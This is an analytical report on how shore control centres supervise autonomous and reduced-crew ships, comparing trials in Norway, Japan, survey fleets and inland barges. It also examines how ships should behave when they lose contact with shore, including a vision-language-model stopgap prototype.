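Frikk Sandvik, who coordinates Chief-to-Shore, told Workboat365 that "the real work" was changing attitudes and procedures and building trust between the teams at sea and on shore, although he had expected the project to be about technology. Vestly said good tools help, but "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work." Staff are unlikely to make serious complaints in a trade report about their company's milestone, so the two may well have left out some difficulties.

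ROMAS gives an idea of what those procedures have to cover. Låg points out that an engineer on shore can no longer see, smell or hear the machinery, and has fewer informal conversations with the crew. The engineer also has to guide a less qualified person through manual work remotely. On a conventional ship, the engineer might mention a strange noise to the navigator over coffee, but when the engineer is in Horten, somebody has to decide which noises are worth a call.

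It can also be unclear who is in command. If a motor starts to overheat while the ship is docking, the engineer may want to reduce its power just when the navigator needs it. They have to agree beforehand who decides, and each has to know whether the ship or the centre controls the machinery. ROMAS added a function for transferring command and a procedure for returning it to the bridge.

If remote supervision depends on talking with the crew, as Vestly's remark suggests, it will become harder in the project's next stages, when the crew leaves. An engineer on shore can now ask someone on *Therese* whether there is smoke, but will later have only cameras and sensors. Developers are trying to replace some of the crew's senses. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Uncrewed maritime operations accelerating rapidly across Norwegian ocean technology sector* describes a system, on trial aboard another Norwegian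 ferry, that uses microphones and sound analysis to detect nearby vessels beyond the range of human hearing.

### A traffic light for each ship

Massterly and Kongsberg Maritime want to summarise each ship's data on a dashboard, with "traffic light" displays that need little attention. Holm, Massterly's chief operating officer, distinguishes a low-attention view for supervising a fleet from a high-attention view for controlling one ship in the presentation *Greener, smarter and safer shipping through autonomy*. SINTEF reports that the screens normally show only the most critical information and switch to a full overview when a ship has a problem. Kongsberg Maritime's design keeps a summary of all three ships always visible, so an engineer absorbed in one can still notice a change in the others.

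Some kind of summary is unavoidable, as MUNIN's designers found when they had 870 items to display for six ships. A good summary can also save time in an emergency. The wall screen in the ROMAS control room showed the number of people aboard, taken from the ticket system, so nobody had to look it up before an evacuation.

The ROMAS tests also exposed a weakness of simple lights. Låg concluded that alarms should describe the fault, and that designers must avoid "common" alarms, which combine several faults in one signal. A single light for a whole ship is such an alarm. If it turns red, the engineer knows which ship has a problem but not whether the cause is a fire or a failed pump. The display should therefore name the fault beside the light and link directly to the measurements.

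Slow changes are easier to miss. Suppose a bearing normally runs at 60 degrees, its light turns yellow at 80, and damage begins at 90. If the temperature rises by one degree a minute, the light stays green for 20 minutes, which leaves ten minutes to act. An engineer who saw the temperature curve rising could act much earlier. A lower limit would give more warning but also more false alarms. A light that responded to the rate of change would avoid some of those false alarms.

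A status light that resets itself can also hide a pattern of repeated alarms. On *Viking Sky*, 18 oil alarms each cleared within seconds, so a simple status light would have returned to green every time. A count of recent alarms next to the light would take up little space and show that something was wrong.

For machinery, the summary is probably worth having even though it hides detail, because an engineer usually has several minutes to open the details. But a navigator who has been looking at a green light and learns that a ship is about to collide has to work out the traffic situation from scratch. Massterly could test this by giving operators the same fault with and without the summary and timing how long they take to find the cause.

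### Raising the ratio one ship at a time

One advantage of the stepwise method is that any new difficulty was likely to come from the extra ship, because Massterly kept to one job and a fixed group of ships while it raised the number per engineer. People on board could also step in if the engineer missed something. The company could have gone back to two ships per engineer by returning an engineer to the third, which is much easier than finding a crew for a ship built without cabins.

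The people on board also make the results harder to interpret. If a navigator smells burning and calls Horten before the engineer has noticed an alarm, the trial goes well even though the shore engineer was too slow. A fair record would list every problem the crew noticed first. The engineers also had months of experience by February 2026, and their skill may have hidden some of the extra work.

Some risks don't appear in the early steps. With one ship, two calls cannot come at the same time. An engineer who supervises two ships for months without getting simultaneous calls may still get them with three.

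The three ships are also seldom under way together. Yara's 2024 figures put *Yara Birkeland* at about two and a half trips a week, which is five hours of sailing if each return takes another hour. All three ships could then be at sea together for no more than five hours a week. By a common statistical rule, if a trial of $N$ hours passes without a serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as about

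$$\frac{3}{N} \text{ per hour}$$

at 95% confidence. A year at five hours a week gives 260 hours, and a perfect record over that time would not rule out one serious failure every 87 hours. More frequent sailings would help, and so would faults that the testers introduce on purpose, as in ROMAS. Waiting for accidents that almost never happen is a slow way to learn whether a third ship is safe.

An-Magritt Ryste of Kongsberg Maritime told Blair that the navigator would move ashore next and the master last. A shore navigator should start with one ship, even if the engineer can supervise three. The engineer's ratio would also need reviewing, because the people who can now smell smoke or restart a pump by hand will no longer be aboard. The MASS Code suggests a review when a centre adds a ship, and a review is at least as justified when a ship loses a crew member.

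### The promise of a crewless ship

When Yara and Kongsberg announced *Yara Birkeland* in 2017, they expected the ship to sail with a crew in 2018, by remote control in 2019 and fully autonomously from 2020 (gCaptain, *World's First Zero-Emission, Fully Autonomous Ship Planned for 2020*). The target for full autonomy had already slipped to 2022 before the pandemic interrupted the project (Maritime Business World, *Yara Birkeland project paused due to coronavirus*).

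For most of the time since the ship entered service in the spring of 2022, crewless operation was expected within three years. About a year and a half into service, its project leader hoped for autonomy within two years, according to Maritime Danmark's *Yara Birkeland sejler fortsat med besætning*. In May 2024 a senior Kongsberg Maritime executive aimed for crewless sailing some time in 2025. In June 2026 SINTEF still listed the transfer of the navigator and the captain as goals.

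Knut Midtsian, Yara's interface manager for the ship, blamed both technical solutions that took longer than expected to make robust and the lack of regulations. Ryste called the shipping industry "conservative" but did not want to blame only regulators. The technical and regulatory explanations are both plausible, but the missing rules cannot explain everything, because in 2024 the crew still had to moor the ship by hand and Yara had not begun testing the AI system meant to interpret the ship's surroundings.

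SINTEF's article also describes a demonstration on the Oslofjord in late May 2026. According to the institute, it showed that a fleet of several vessels is feasible in real conditions. The demonstration was meant to convince customers and authorities, and such a short event provides little evidence about a navigator's workload over months of ordinary shifts.

Partners also describe the goal differently. Ryste's final stage has "no people onboard". *SEAMLESS demonstrates solutions for autonomous maritime logistics* (2026), an account of the same demonstrations by the European logistics group ALICE, presents the control centre as human oversight "rather than replacing crews entirely". Even with no crew aboard, Massterly may not need many fewer people at first. Holm's slides list 15 masters, navigators, electricians and engineers, and the company planned to move all their positions ashore once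 the ships were fully autonomous.

*Yara Birkeland* has been useful in the meantime. It carried 21,826 containers in its first two years. Yara's adviser Jon Sletten said the company saves money on each one, although the investment will take a very long time to pay back.

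## Trials in Japan, survey fleets and inland barges

Massterly publishes how many ships each of its engineers supervises. Operators elsewhere more often give how many ships a whole centre supports, and centres with the same figure can have very different workloads. Operations in Japan, in offshore surveying and on European waterways also differ in who stays on board and what the people on shore do.

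### Four ships in Japan

The Nippon Foundation, a private grant-maker, launched a programme called MEGURI2040 in February 2020 because Japan's coastal shipping is running short of seafarers. The foundation wants autonomous navigation to account for half of domestic shipping by 2040. Six vessels made demonstration voyages in early 2022. For the second stage, 53 companies worked together to equip four ships, all of which now sail commercially, according to the Nippon Foundation (2026).

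| Ship | Type and gross tonnage | Route | Passed government inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olympia Dream Seto* | passenger ferry, 942 | Okayama to the island of Shodoshima | December 2025 |
| *Genbu* | new container ship, 5,689 | Kobe to Tokyo, with stops | January 2026 |
| *Hokuren Maru No. 2* | ship for wheeled cargo, 11,413 | Hitachi to Kushiro | March 2026 |
| *Mikage* | container ship, 749 | Kobe to Nagoya | March 2026 |

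All of these ships still have crews. Satoru Kuwahara, who directs the project's consortium, explains the concept in *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026), an article from the Japanese shipping company NYK. The bridge may be empty when conditions permit, but people remain on the ship and take over in heavy traffic or when the system becomes unstable. A coastal cargo ship of *Mikage*'s size or larger normally has six watchkeepers, who work in pairs. Kuwahara expects the software to replace one member of each pair. The chief engineer would move to a shore centre, and another engineer would stay on board.

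The DFFAS+ Consortium's overview, *DFFAS+ 概要説明*, written by the companies involved, describes five statuses that a ship moves between during a voyage. In the highest, nobody helps navigate. In the second, a person occasionally checks whether the system is working properly, and in the third, a person also approves some of its actions. In the two lowest, someone must constantly watch the surroundings, and in the lowest, the crew steers.

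The Foundation calls this "Level 4", a term from the car industry for driving without human intervention under set conditions. The consortium counts a ship as Level 4 if its software and operating procedures together reach that level, whereas a car's software has to reach it alone. MarineLink's *ClassNK Awards Autonomous Notation to Domestic Container Ship* (2026) reports that the classification society ClassNK gave *Genbu* a more modest notation, "AUTO-Nav2(All)". According to Yamada's *Overview of Inspections Conducted by ClassNK in the MEGURI2040* (2026), the 2 means that humans monitor the system in use, and human intervention becomes basically unnecessary only at level 3. Anyone who took "Level 4" to mean an unattended ship would overestimate how many such ships one person could supervise.

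### Two centres for the four ships

The project's permanent centre is at the headquarters of the electronics company Furuno in Nishinomiya. Two people at a desk there can watch the whole fleet around the clock, following each ship's status, system faults and the weather. In separate booths, a captain or chief engineer can help a single ship with voyage planning or a technical fault, and operate some machinery remotely. A senior navigator and a chief engineer direct the centre and move to a booth when a ship needs them.

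The second centre is in a trailer, so that staff can tow it to safety in a disaster and keep supporting the ships. It has one booth for a navigator and another for an engineer (Nippon Foundation, *World’s First “Mobile Fleet Operation Center” Completed to Provide Remote Navigational Support*, 2025). According to Nippon Foundation's *World’s First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan* (2026), the centre supported *Olympia Dream Seto* from the port of Shin-Okayama in a demonstration on 10 December 2025. Its staff can analyse the weather and monitor the ship's equipment for faults.

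When the permanent centre opened, the Nippon Foundation (2024) announced that it would support four ships simultaneously. That is the number per centre, so two navigators sharing the fleet desk equally would have two ships each, while a single navigator in the trailer would have all four. The engineer would have only one ship, because *Genbu* is the only one whose engines are monitored remotely, according to *実証運航船４隻の比較*, a comparison of the ships by Japan's transport ministry (MLIT).

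The ministry's comparison also lists remote monitoring as an optional function. People still have to identify other vessels' lights, sound signals and distress calls, and on the ferry they also do the work that cameras do on the other three ships. The shore staff therefore supplement the watch kept on board, and monitoring four ships would be much more work for them if the crews left.

In March 2026 the project held what Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) describes as the first test of its kind. Neither this announcement nor the Foundation's August update reports how long the test lasted, how many people were on duty, or how often the centres intervened.

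The closest substitute comes from 2022, when a container ship sailed from Tokyo to Ise Bay and back using the consortium's system. The consortium reports "unmanned navigation rates" of 97.4% and 99.7%, the share of each leg during which the system was running. It was off for 31 minutes on the way out and 4 minutes on the way back. The system carried out 107 avoidance manoeuvres on the outward leg.

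If four ships each needed a navigator as often as this one did on the outward leg, and independently of each other, two or more would need one at the same time for about five and a half minutes a day. At the return leg's rate, the overlap would be about six seconds a day. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 50, even though they come from the same ship on the same route within four days, so one round trip is far too little experience to base a staffing plan on.

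### Stricter limits for each added ship

In *Assumptions Regarding the Envisioned MASS*, Kondo (2026), of Japan's maritime training agency, proposes tightening the conditions in which a ship's software may navigate as the shore team takes on more ships. In the example, when the team watches only one ship, that ship may sail anywhere outside Tokyo Bay and the Seto Inland Sea with up to three other vessels within a set distance. If the team also watches a second ship, the first must be in open sea with at most one other vessel nearby. With three or four ships, there must be no other vessel nearby. Kondo leaves the distances blank.

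Under this rule, a team could have four ships only for part of the time. If each ship has another vessel within the set distance for a fraction $q$ of the time, independently of the others, all four are clear for

$$(1-q)^4.$$

For $q = 0.1$, that is 66% of the time. The rest of the time, the team would have to give up at least one ship. *Proposed Competency Requirements and Training Curriculum for RO* (Kondo, 2026) accordingly includes the ability to hand ships to a colleague in its draft requirements for remote operators.

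Kondo also assumes that two people on shore are responsible for ships whose bridges are empty. The first watches, reports dangers and steers on instruction, and the second decides on evasive manoeuvres and carries them out. If one ship's automation degrades, both stay with it until two crew members reach the bridge, and a different pair immediately takes over the other ships. A centre with four ships would need four people available, or one per ship. A larger centre could share the reserve pair among several groups of ships, as long as a storm or software fault didn't affect all the groups at once.

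*Multi-vessel Monitoring* (Murai, 2026) describes an experiment in Tokyo in which an experienced captain watched replayed data from four vessels, which no one did in the simulator experiments in Norway and the Netherlands. The captain worked through six scenarios with an eye tracker and a heart monitor. The captain's workload stayed stable, but the focus of attention depended on how congested the water was. Murai concludes that operators need experience of the ship and the sea area.

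This is mildly encouraging for assigning four ships to one operator. But the ships in a replay do not respond to commands, so the captain never had to steer one while the other three sailed on. Murai also does not compare this with the same captain watching a single ship.

### Inspections and a fire drill

The ministry certifies autonomous ships in two stages. A ship first sails as an "initial" autonomous ship, on which people take part in every task the navigation system performs. After a survey at sea, it may use the system without the developers on board. *Outline of the survey method for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (Midorikawa, 2026) lists the simulations that the applicant must run beforehand. They include 84 basic encounters, 67 of them with two other vessels at once, and scenarios based on the ship's intended waters and on past accidents. Experts judge the manoeuvres,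 and an inspector checks functions such as the fallback and the override.

These are demanding tests of one ship's software. Midorikawa's outline includes no test in which one person on shore deals with several ships. The four certificates are therefore evidence that the ships can sail with their crews, but they provide little evidence about the staffing of the centres.

The ministry has also looked at workload on board. MLIT's *第５回自動運航船検討会（議事概要）* (2025) records that a participant at the expert panel's June 2025 meeting asked whether the project should pause or add staff if crews were overworked, and that officials promised to monitor the situation. MLIT's *MEGURIの４隻の実証運航で検証する事項* lists data to collect on the trial voyages, including how people responded to alarms and how the crew's work changed. MLIT's *第６回「自動運航船検討会」を開催します* (2026) announced an interim report on workload for 5 August 2026.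 The same kinds of records from the two shore centres would be the most useful data the project could contribute to IMO's experience-building phase.

A drill on *Genbu* exposed a danger of smaller crews. *Engine Room Fire Drill Under Reduced Onboard Crewing* (Sakurai, 2026) describes how six people, instead of the usual eight or nine, practised flooding the engine room with carbon dioxide while the ship lay at a quay. Their target was ten minutes, and they took 7 minutes 27 seconds the first time and 7 minutes 28 seconds the second.

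In a third run, the first engineer was injured and could not be reached. The rest of the crew took 11 minutes 32 seconds. They had to search for the engineer, and nobody gave clear orders to check where everyone was or to release the gas. Carbon dioxide suffocates anyone left in the room, so the missing check was more serious than the extra time.

In the drill, the chief engineer was on board, led the fire control room and released the gas. Kuwahara's plan would move the chief engineer ashore, so the drill doesn't show that the remaining crew could handle a fire. A fire would probably also occupy the chief engineer at the centre, who might be looking after other ships' engines at the time.

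### Survey and surveillance vessels

Small vessels for surveying and surveillance can already sail without anyone aboard. Haagensen, the Ocean Infinity executive, says "a small onshore team" oversees the company's surveillance vessels in the Middle East, but gives neither the number of vessels nor the size of the team, so the number of vessels per person can't be calculated. The company's account also does not mention any accidents, near misses or failed interventions.

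Ocean Infinity has moved different work to shore from its larger survey vessels, which have small crews. Specialists on shore control survey instruments, help place sensors on the seabed, look out for marine mammals and check the data. Haagensen expects that a client's representative could eventually oversee more than one operation at a time. A specialist who checks data from four vessels isn't responsible for preventing them from colliding, so readers can learn little about navigation from a count of vessels "supported from shore" unless the company counts the two jobs separately.

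Some of these vessels should be easier to supervise than cargo ships. A small survey craft in open water can often slow down or hold its position while it waits for an operator, and with nobody aboard, a mistake endangers fewer people. But nobody is there to restart a computer by hand when communications fail, and outages have already cut uncrewed vessels off from shore. Haagensen concedes that the model is more demanding than conventional operation because the company has to design recovery procedures in advance.

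Regulation varies by country, and Gilissen points out that differing standards make it harder for one centre to run vessels in several regions. Britain has drafted common standards for control-room staff. Its *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework* lists what an operator must know and lets candidates demonstrate it through approved courses, simulators, practical training or an examination.

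Ocean Infinity also plans a trial with the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore in the port's much busier waters, according to CNA's *MPA, Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote marine operations in Singapore* (17 August 2026). If each operator there has only one vessel, as harbour work may require, the trial will test remote operation in traffic but provide no evidence on supervising several vessels at once.

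The trial was one of several initiatives at a safety event in Singapore, along with confidential reporting of maritime near misses. Near misses are much more common than collisions, so reports from shore operators could reveal an excessive workload long before an accident did.

### Barges steered from shore

On inland waterways in Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany, captains steer barges themselves from control rooms, with help from software. The main company is Seafar, based in Antwerp. Its control stations have live camera pictures, radar, charts and joysticks. *Beyond Technology Scaling remote operations* (Kia, 2026), a presentation by a Seafar project manager, claims more than 25,000 hours of operation and more than 55 equipped vessels.

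These figures come to about 450 hours per equipped vessel, or 19 days of continuous sailing. Kia lists a move from "single vessel" to "multi-vessel" among the changes in a captain's job, but does not say how many vessels a captain now has or whether they are handled at the same time.

Seafar opened its German centre in Duisburg on 28 February 2024, according to MarineLink's *Germany Opens Remote-Controlled Center for Inland Shipping* (2024). Splash247's *Seafar starts up Germany’s first remote-controlled inland waterway shipping centre* reports that the centre had three workplaces for skippers and that five vessels were equipped for the test phase. These figures don't show whether any skipper steered more than one vessel at once, so dividing them to get 1.7 vessels per workplace could give a misleading supervision ratio.

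Owners can save labour by sharing captains between barges, even if each captain steers only one at a time. If five barges each sail ten hours a day and spend the rest of the time loading or waiting, they need 50 hours of steering a day. Three workplaces staffed around the clock provide 72. A captain who has brought one barge to a terminal can start on another without travelling to it. When more than three barges are ready to leave at once, the extra ones can wait at the quay, which is far safer than waiting for a captain's attention while under way.

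Authorities have granted permits for specific stretches of water. By early 2024 Seafar and its partners had permits for tests on the lower Rhine and were applying for permits on other parts of the Rhine and on German canals. In January 2026 the barge company HGK (2026) announced a one-year test permit from the Flemish waterways authority for a vessel carrying dangerous goods east of Antwerp. The permit also provides for a possible extension of the vessel's sailing time.

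The Flemish permit lets the barge sail with one shipmaster and one sailor instead of two shipmasters, Transport Journal reports. In the earlier tests in the Netherlands and Germany, shipmasters stayed on board while the barges were controlled from shore. Even under this looser permit, the two people on board can moor the barge, look for leaks and tell the captain on shore what the cameras miss.

Kia's presentation contains no accident figures, so readers cannot calculate an accident rate from its 25,000 hours. Even if there were no accidents in that time, the true rate could still be as high as one serious accident about every 8,300 hours, by the statistical rule applied earlier to Massterly. To compare these barges with conventional ones, a regulator would also need to know how many of the hours were in locks, in busy channels or with a second shipmaster on board. Kia complains that the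 rules vary between authorities and assume people on board, but an authority has good reason to keep requiring people on board until it has these figures.

### An empty bridge with the crew on board

Another group of companies avoids one-to-many supervision. In June 2026, the shipowner Polaris Shipping, the navigation-software company Avikus, its parent HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the classification society ABS agreed to study a "conditional unmanned bridge". According to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026), the officers would leave the bridge only in specific low-risk conditions, such as an open-ocean passage. Each crew would remain on board and still have only one ship.

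The test case is an ore carrier of 325,000 deadweight tonnes that spends much of its time far from land. Polaris will use operating data, including its crews' response times, to determine when the bridge can be left unmanned. Avikus will define how the software should work, Hyundai will review the ship's design, and ABS will assess safety and compliance with existing rules. The project is still only a study, but Avikus expects the unmanned bridge to be the first kind of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the MASS Code.

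The idea extends the practice of leaving the engine room empty at night to the bridge, where there is less time to respond. Suppose an officer needs five minutes to wake, reach the bridge and understand the situation. In that time, two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each would get 2.5 nautical miles closer, and a loaded ore carrier would then need more room to turn. The software would therefore have to recognise the danger while the ships were still well over 2.5 nautical miles apart. A shore operator with no other ship to attend to might respond sooner.

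Onboard crews have their main advantage over a shared operator when several ships have the same fault, because each crew handles only its own ship. They can also take control without a satellite link and make repairs by hand.

The savings are smaller, however. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* describes the aim as better safety and fewer labour hours. The ship still needs cabins and enough people for port, emergencies and maintenance, so this approach does less to relieve a shortage of seafarers than a crewless ship would. It might let officers sleep more, which could be worthwhile in itself.

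MEGURI2040 combines the two approaches, with people aboard who can return to the bridge and others ashore who support several ships. In the table below, only Massterly has a published number of ships per person, and that number covers machinery alone.

| Operation | Who is on board | Work done on shore | Published ratio | What the authority requires | Known problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massterly | bridge crew | supervising machinery | three ships per engineer | separate approvals for one ship and then two | repeated delays to crewless sailing |
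| MEGURI2040 | crew, with reductions planned | monitoring, voyage planning, engine support | four ships per centre, none per person | four-step survey of each ship's navigation system | confused command in a fire drill with a casualty |
| Ocean Infinity | nobody on some vessels, small crews on others | supervising vessels, survey work | "multiple" vessels per centre, no number | varies by country | no incident figures from Haagensen |
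| Seafar | reduced crew | steering | none per captain | permits for particular waterways, for one year in the Flemish case | no accident figures from Kia |
| Conditional unmanned bridge | crew, with the bridge sometimes empty | none planned in the study | one ship per crew | not yet settled; ABS is comparing the concept with current rules | no trial yet |

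## What a ship does when it loses contact with shore

Most of the ships in these trials have people aboard who can take the helm if the ship loses contact with the control room. A crewless ship has only its software and the instructions people gave it beforehand, so its owner has to decide before the voyage what it will do without a supervisor. The right choice depends on where the ship is when it loses contact.

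### How links fail

Close to land, a ship can connect through mobile networks or coastal radio, but further out it depends on satellites. Hills and buildings can block the signal, heavy rain weakens it, and a ship can sail out of range. Neurohr and colleagues list hazards of a shore centre, including disturbance on a channel that has no backup, poorly handled dead zones, and jamming. A fault at a satellite company can disconnect all its customers. A fire, power cut or software crash at the centre can isolate ships whose equipment still works.

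Average uptime figures are little help in planning for lost contact because they don't show how long each outage lasts. Futurism's *Hefty Payload* quotes the satellite network Starlink's promise of "more than 99.9 percent average uptime", which allows up to nearly nine hours of downtime a year. That could be 86 seconds a day, which a ship could wait out in most waters, or a single outage that lasts all night.

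A second link helps if the two rarely fail together. Suppose each link is down for a fraction $q$ of the time, and a fraction $\beta$ of that downtime has a cause that disables both. The ship then has no link for about

$$\beta q + q^2$$

of the time. With $q = 0.001$ and no shared causes, that is 32 seconds a year. If a tenth of the downtime has a shared cause, it is 53 minutes. A backup antenna on the same mast, with the same power supply, may therefore add much less protection than the owner expects.

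### Why a slow link can be worse than none

When a connection fails completely, the operator's screen stops updating and the ship stops receiving signals, so both sides can notice and begin their emergency routines. A slow or partial connection may trigger neither routine, because some data still gets through.

The operator may then steer using outdated data. Neurohr and colleagues give the example of a display that does not adequately warn the operator when this happens. Two ships approaching head-on, each at 16 knots, get almost 500 metres closer in 30 seconds, so a gap that looks wide on a delayed radar picture may already have closed.

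Commands can also arrive late. An order to turn away from a ferry might reach the ship after two minutes, when the turn would take it into the ferry's path. If the ship receives a command but its confirmation is lost, the operator may repeat the command. Repeating "steer 090 degrees" does no harm, but repeating "turn ten degrees to starboard" makes the ship turn twenty. Designers can reduce these risks by putting a time on every message, so that the ship rejects old commands and the operator's screen shows how old its data is. Commands that name a final heading or position are also safer than commands that add to the previous one.

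Designers must also choose how long a ship should wait before it treats silence as a lost link. Suppose the connection drops for five seconds twenty times a day, and for more than a minute once a month. With a limit of three seconds, the ship would begin its emergency routine twenty times a day and confuse the vessels around it. With a limit of 60 seconds, it would do so about once a month, but at 12 knots it would travel 370 metres before reacting. A longer limit makes more sense in open sea than in a harbour. Once the link returns, the ship should check that the connection stays up before giving control back to shore, or control could change hands with every interruption.

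### From normal operation to fallback

The MASS Code has terms for how far a ship has departed from its normal condition. Which term applies depends on the ship's operational envelope, a description of its capabilities and limits that covers the connection to shore as well as weather, traffic and geography. The examples below are for a hypothetical ship whose envelope requires a connection to shore in coastal waters.

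| Term | Meaning in the Code | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | the ship is within its envelope | two links work |
| Degraded state | a deviation that could lead to a fallback state | one link fails and the other carries all the data |
| Fallback state | a predefined state for a ship that cannot stay within its envelope | both links fail and the ship anchors |
| Contingency plan | predefined actions for a deviation that goes beyond the fallback state | the anchor drags and the centre sends a tug |
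| Unsafe state | the ship is outside its envelope but not in a fallback state, and an accident could follow | both links fail and the ship sails on with no plan for doing so |

A ship in a degraded state may continue its voyage, because one system can be outside its design conditions while the ship as a whole remains within its operational envelope. The Code's chapter on system design uses "fallback state" for a system that keeps working at reduced performance, which blurs this distinction.

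If a large ship's fallback state is to lie stopped and it needs ten minutes to stop, it could meet the definition of an unsafe state for those ten minutes. An owner can avoid this by including the slowing-down in the fallback state, or by having the ship slow down as soon as its last remaining link begins to deteriorate. The Code supports early action by listing separate alerts for recognising the need to enter a fallback state and for entering it.

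A ship may have several fallback states. IMO's model form for the ship's record has space for when the ship should enter each state, how it should respond, and the order in which it should try them. These entries can differ between parts of the voyage. Each response must be testable. If the risk assessment calls for it, the ship should always have at least two fallback states that do not depend on each other, so two that need the same engine would not qualify.

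Some of these provisions are hard to meet when the link has failed. Under the Code, the ship should notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state, but a disconnected ship cannot do so. Staff have to infer what it is doing from its silence and its record, though they may still be able to track it through AIS, the radio system ships use to broadcast their positions. Having few, predictable fallback states makes the ship's behaviour easier to infer, and also helps the coastguard and nearby vessels.

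The master must approve the voyage plan, and a disconnected ship cannot receive new approval, so any long detour to a sheltered bay needs approval in advance. Christensen and colleagues avoid this problem in their system by allowing only short manoeuvres that leave the plan unchanged. A master on shore remains responsible for the ship throughout an outage, even though they can no longer intervene.

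### Rules for the link and the centre

The Code sets no minimum data rate, maximum delay or longest permitted outage. The owner must define what the connection has to achieve in each part of the voyage and each mode of operation, monitor it against those requirements, and have measures ready for when it falls short, including entering a fallback state when necessary. A ship in mid-ocean can therefore manage with position reports and engine data, while a ship being steered remotely needs live video.

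Under one rule, connectivity should continue "at capacity" after any single failure, so a backup that can carry only text messages would not be enough for a ship whose operator needs video. The owner must also rank the data in advance, so that the most important data gets through if capacity falls anyway. For example, a collision alarm should be sent before a routine fuel report.

Machinery should support the fallback states and tolerate a lost or unusable connection. An engine should not shut down just because the engineer on shore can no longer monitor it. The ship must also have enough electrical power to maintain the fallback state. A battery-powered ship that uses thrusters to hold its position can do so only until the battery runs low.

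Neither the centre's failure nor its recovery should put a ship into an unsafe state. Recovery can be dangerous because a restarted computer might send commands that operators entered before the crash. Operators must also be able to transfer a ship safely during an emergency at the centre, without two places controlling it at once. If a second centre takes over while a poor link still connects the ship to the first, the ship needs a clear rule for whose commands to follow.

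If an intruder gets into the control centre, the link still works but someone else may be using it. The security provisions in IMO's Code include early detection and a separate mechanism that safely isolates the centre and shuts down its communications and control. Each ship then enters a fallback state, or another secure location takes control, which may be the ship itself. The centre may reconnect only after its security has been restored and validated.

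Communication should continue through a security event if possible. If it fails, the ship should be able to stay in an appropriate fallback state until secure communication and control return. The Code doesn't limit how long this may take, and investigating a computer break-in can take days. A state that is safe for an hour, such as drifting well offshore, may not be safe for days.

### The same failure in two places

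A hypothetical crewless container ship loses all contact with shore at two in the morning. It is in open sea, its collision-avoidance software works, and the nearest vessel is ten nautical miles away. In three hours it will reach a fishing ground where it will need an operator's help.

The AUTOSHIP test compares how long a ship can safely wait with how long the operator needs to respond. During an outage of length $T_{out}$, the operator cannot even begin, so the test becomes

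$$T_{out} + T_{MR} \leq T_{DL}.$$

If the operator needs ten minutes to understand the situation once the link returns, the ship can sail on through an outage of up to two hours and 50 minutes. Slowing down would give it more time. It could also stop and drift. At one knot, it would take six hours to reach shallow water six miles away.

On another day the link fails while an operator is steering the same ship through a channel 200 metres wide. The ship is moving at six knots and the next bend is half a nautical mile ahead, so it will reach the bend in five minutes. The operator was already following the situation and would need only two minutes to resume steering, but an outage of more than three minutes would leave too little time.

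Stopping would make matters worse. The ship is in the middle of the channel, with 87.5 metres between its side and the edge. A sideways current of one knot would carry it that far in less than three minutes, sooner than it would have reached the bend if it had kept going.

| Response | In open sea with little traffic | In the narrow channel | What must still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and drift | safe for hours if there is no danger downwind | the current may put the ship aground in minutes | almost nothing |
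| Anchor | the water is usually too deep | may keep the ship off the bank, but it can swing across the channel | anchor gear, and a seabed that holds |
| Hold position | possible in moderate weather while power lasts | keeps the ship off the bank but in other vessels' way | propulsion, thrusters and positioning |
| Sail on | usually safe along the approved route | clears the channel if the software can handle bends and traffic | propulsion, steering, sensors and navigation software |

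The collision regulations also require vessels to avoid anchoring in a narrow channel if circumstances allow. This applies to autonomous ships too, because the Code gives them no privilege over conventional ships.

In this channel, the best response is probably for the software to take over the steering and continue slowly to a waiting area beyond the bend, or to anchor if the steering fails. Even software that is too unreliable for everyday use in the channel, which may be why the operator was steering, can be safer than letting the ship drift. The owner would have to test the software on this stretch with other vessels present.

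Sailing on also needs the most equipment. If a power failure has disabled the steering as well as the link, the ship may only be able to anchor. The ship's record therefore needs more than one response for each place, and the order in which it lists them matters.

Nobody knows at the start of an outage how long it will last, so a ship in a channel cannot wait three minutes to see whether the link returns. It has to detect the failure and reach a fallback state before the deadline. A good fallback state then extends the deadline, for instance from five minutes to many hours at a sheltered anchorage.

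The owner can also keep the ship out of the channel unless two independent links are working. If only one is working, the ship would wait outside, where it can stop safely. Some voyages would take longer, but the ship would be much less likely to lose contact in the channel.

### A vision-language model as a stopgap

A list of fallback states cannot cover everything a ship might meet. Holding position, which is reasonable in an empty harbour, is dangerous beside a burning boat. Christensen and colleagues designed their prototype to handle such cases between an alert and a human takeover. Its vision-language model chooses between holding position and up to 15 short paths.

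The researchers had 40 test scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. They used an image generator to add the fires and signs to real photographs from their boat. At least 11 people judged each scene, marking every choice they found acceptable and the one they thought best.

The best model, a version of GPT-5 that gave three answers and followed the majority, made a choice that the human judges accepted as a group in 68% of the scenes. Always holding position would have been acceptable in 45%, and always taking the path furthest to starboard in 50%. The size of the model's advantage is uncertain because there were so few scenes, with 95% confidence intervals of 52% to 80% for the model and 31% to 60% for holding position.

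Models described the scenes better than they chose paths. A model that recognises a diver's flag and recommends keeping clear can still pick a path that passes too close to it. Many answers also missed the flag. The lowest-scoring quarter of all scene descriptions included 64% of the answers about diver's flags but only 1% of those about fires.

In simulations of the ten fire scenes, the boat moved at one knot along the path the model had chosen. After a minute it was 3.5 metres further from the fire on average, with results ranging from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further away. Continuing straight ahead instead brought it 4.3 metres closer to the fire. The gain was small, partly because the boat moved so slowly.

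The researchers then made five runs on the water with a diver's flag. They raised the alert by hand, the model chose a path, and an operator on shore took over with a joystick. The sequence worked, but the model took about 30 seconds to answer. The researchers assumed their boat started from rest, whereas a container ship at 12 knots would travel 185 metres in 30 seconds.

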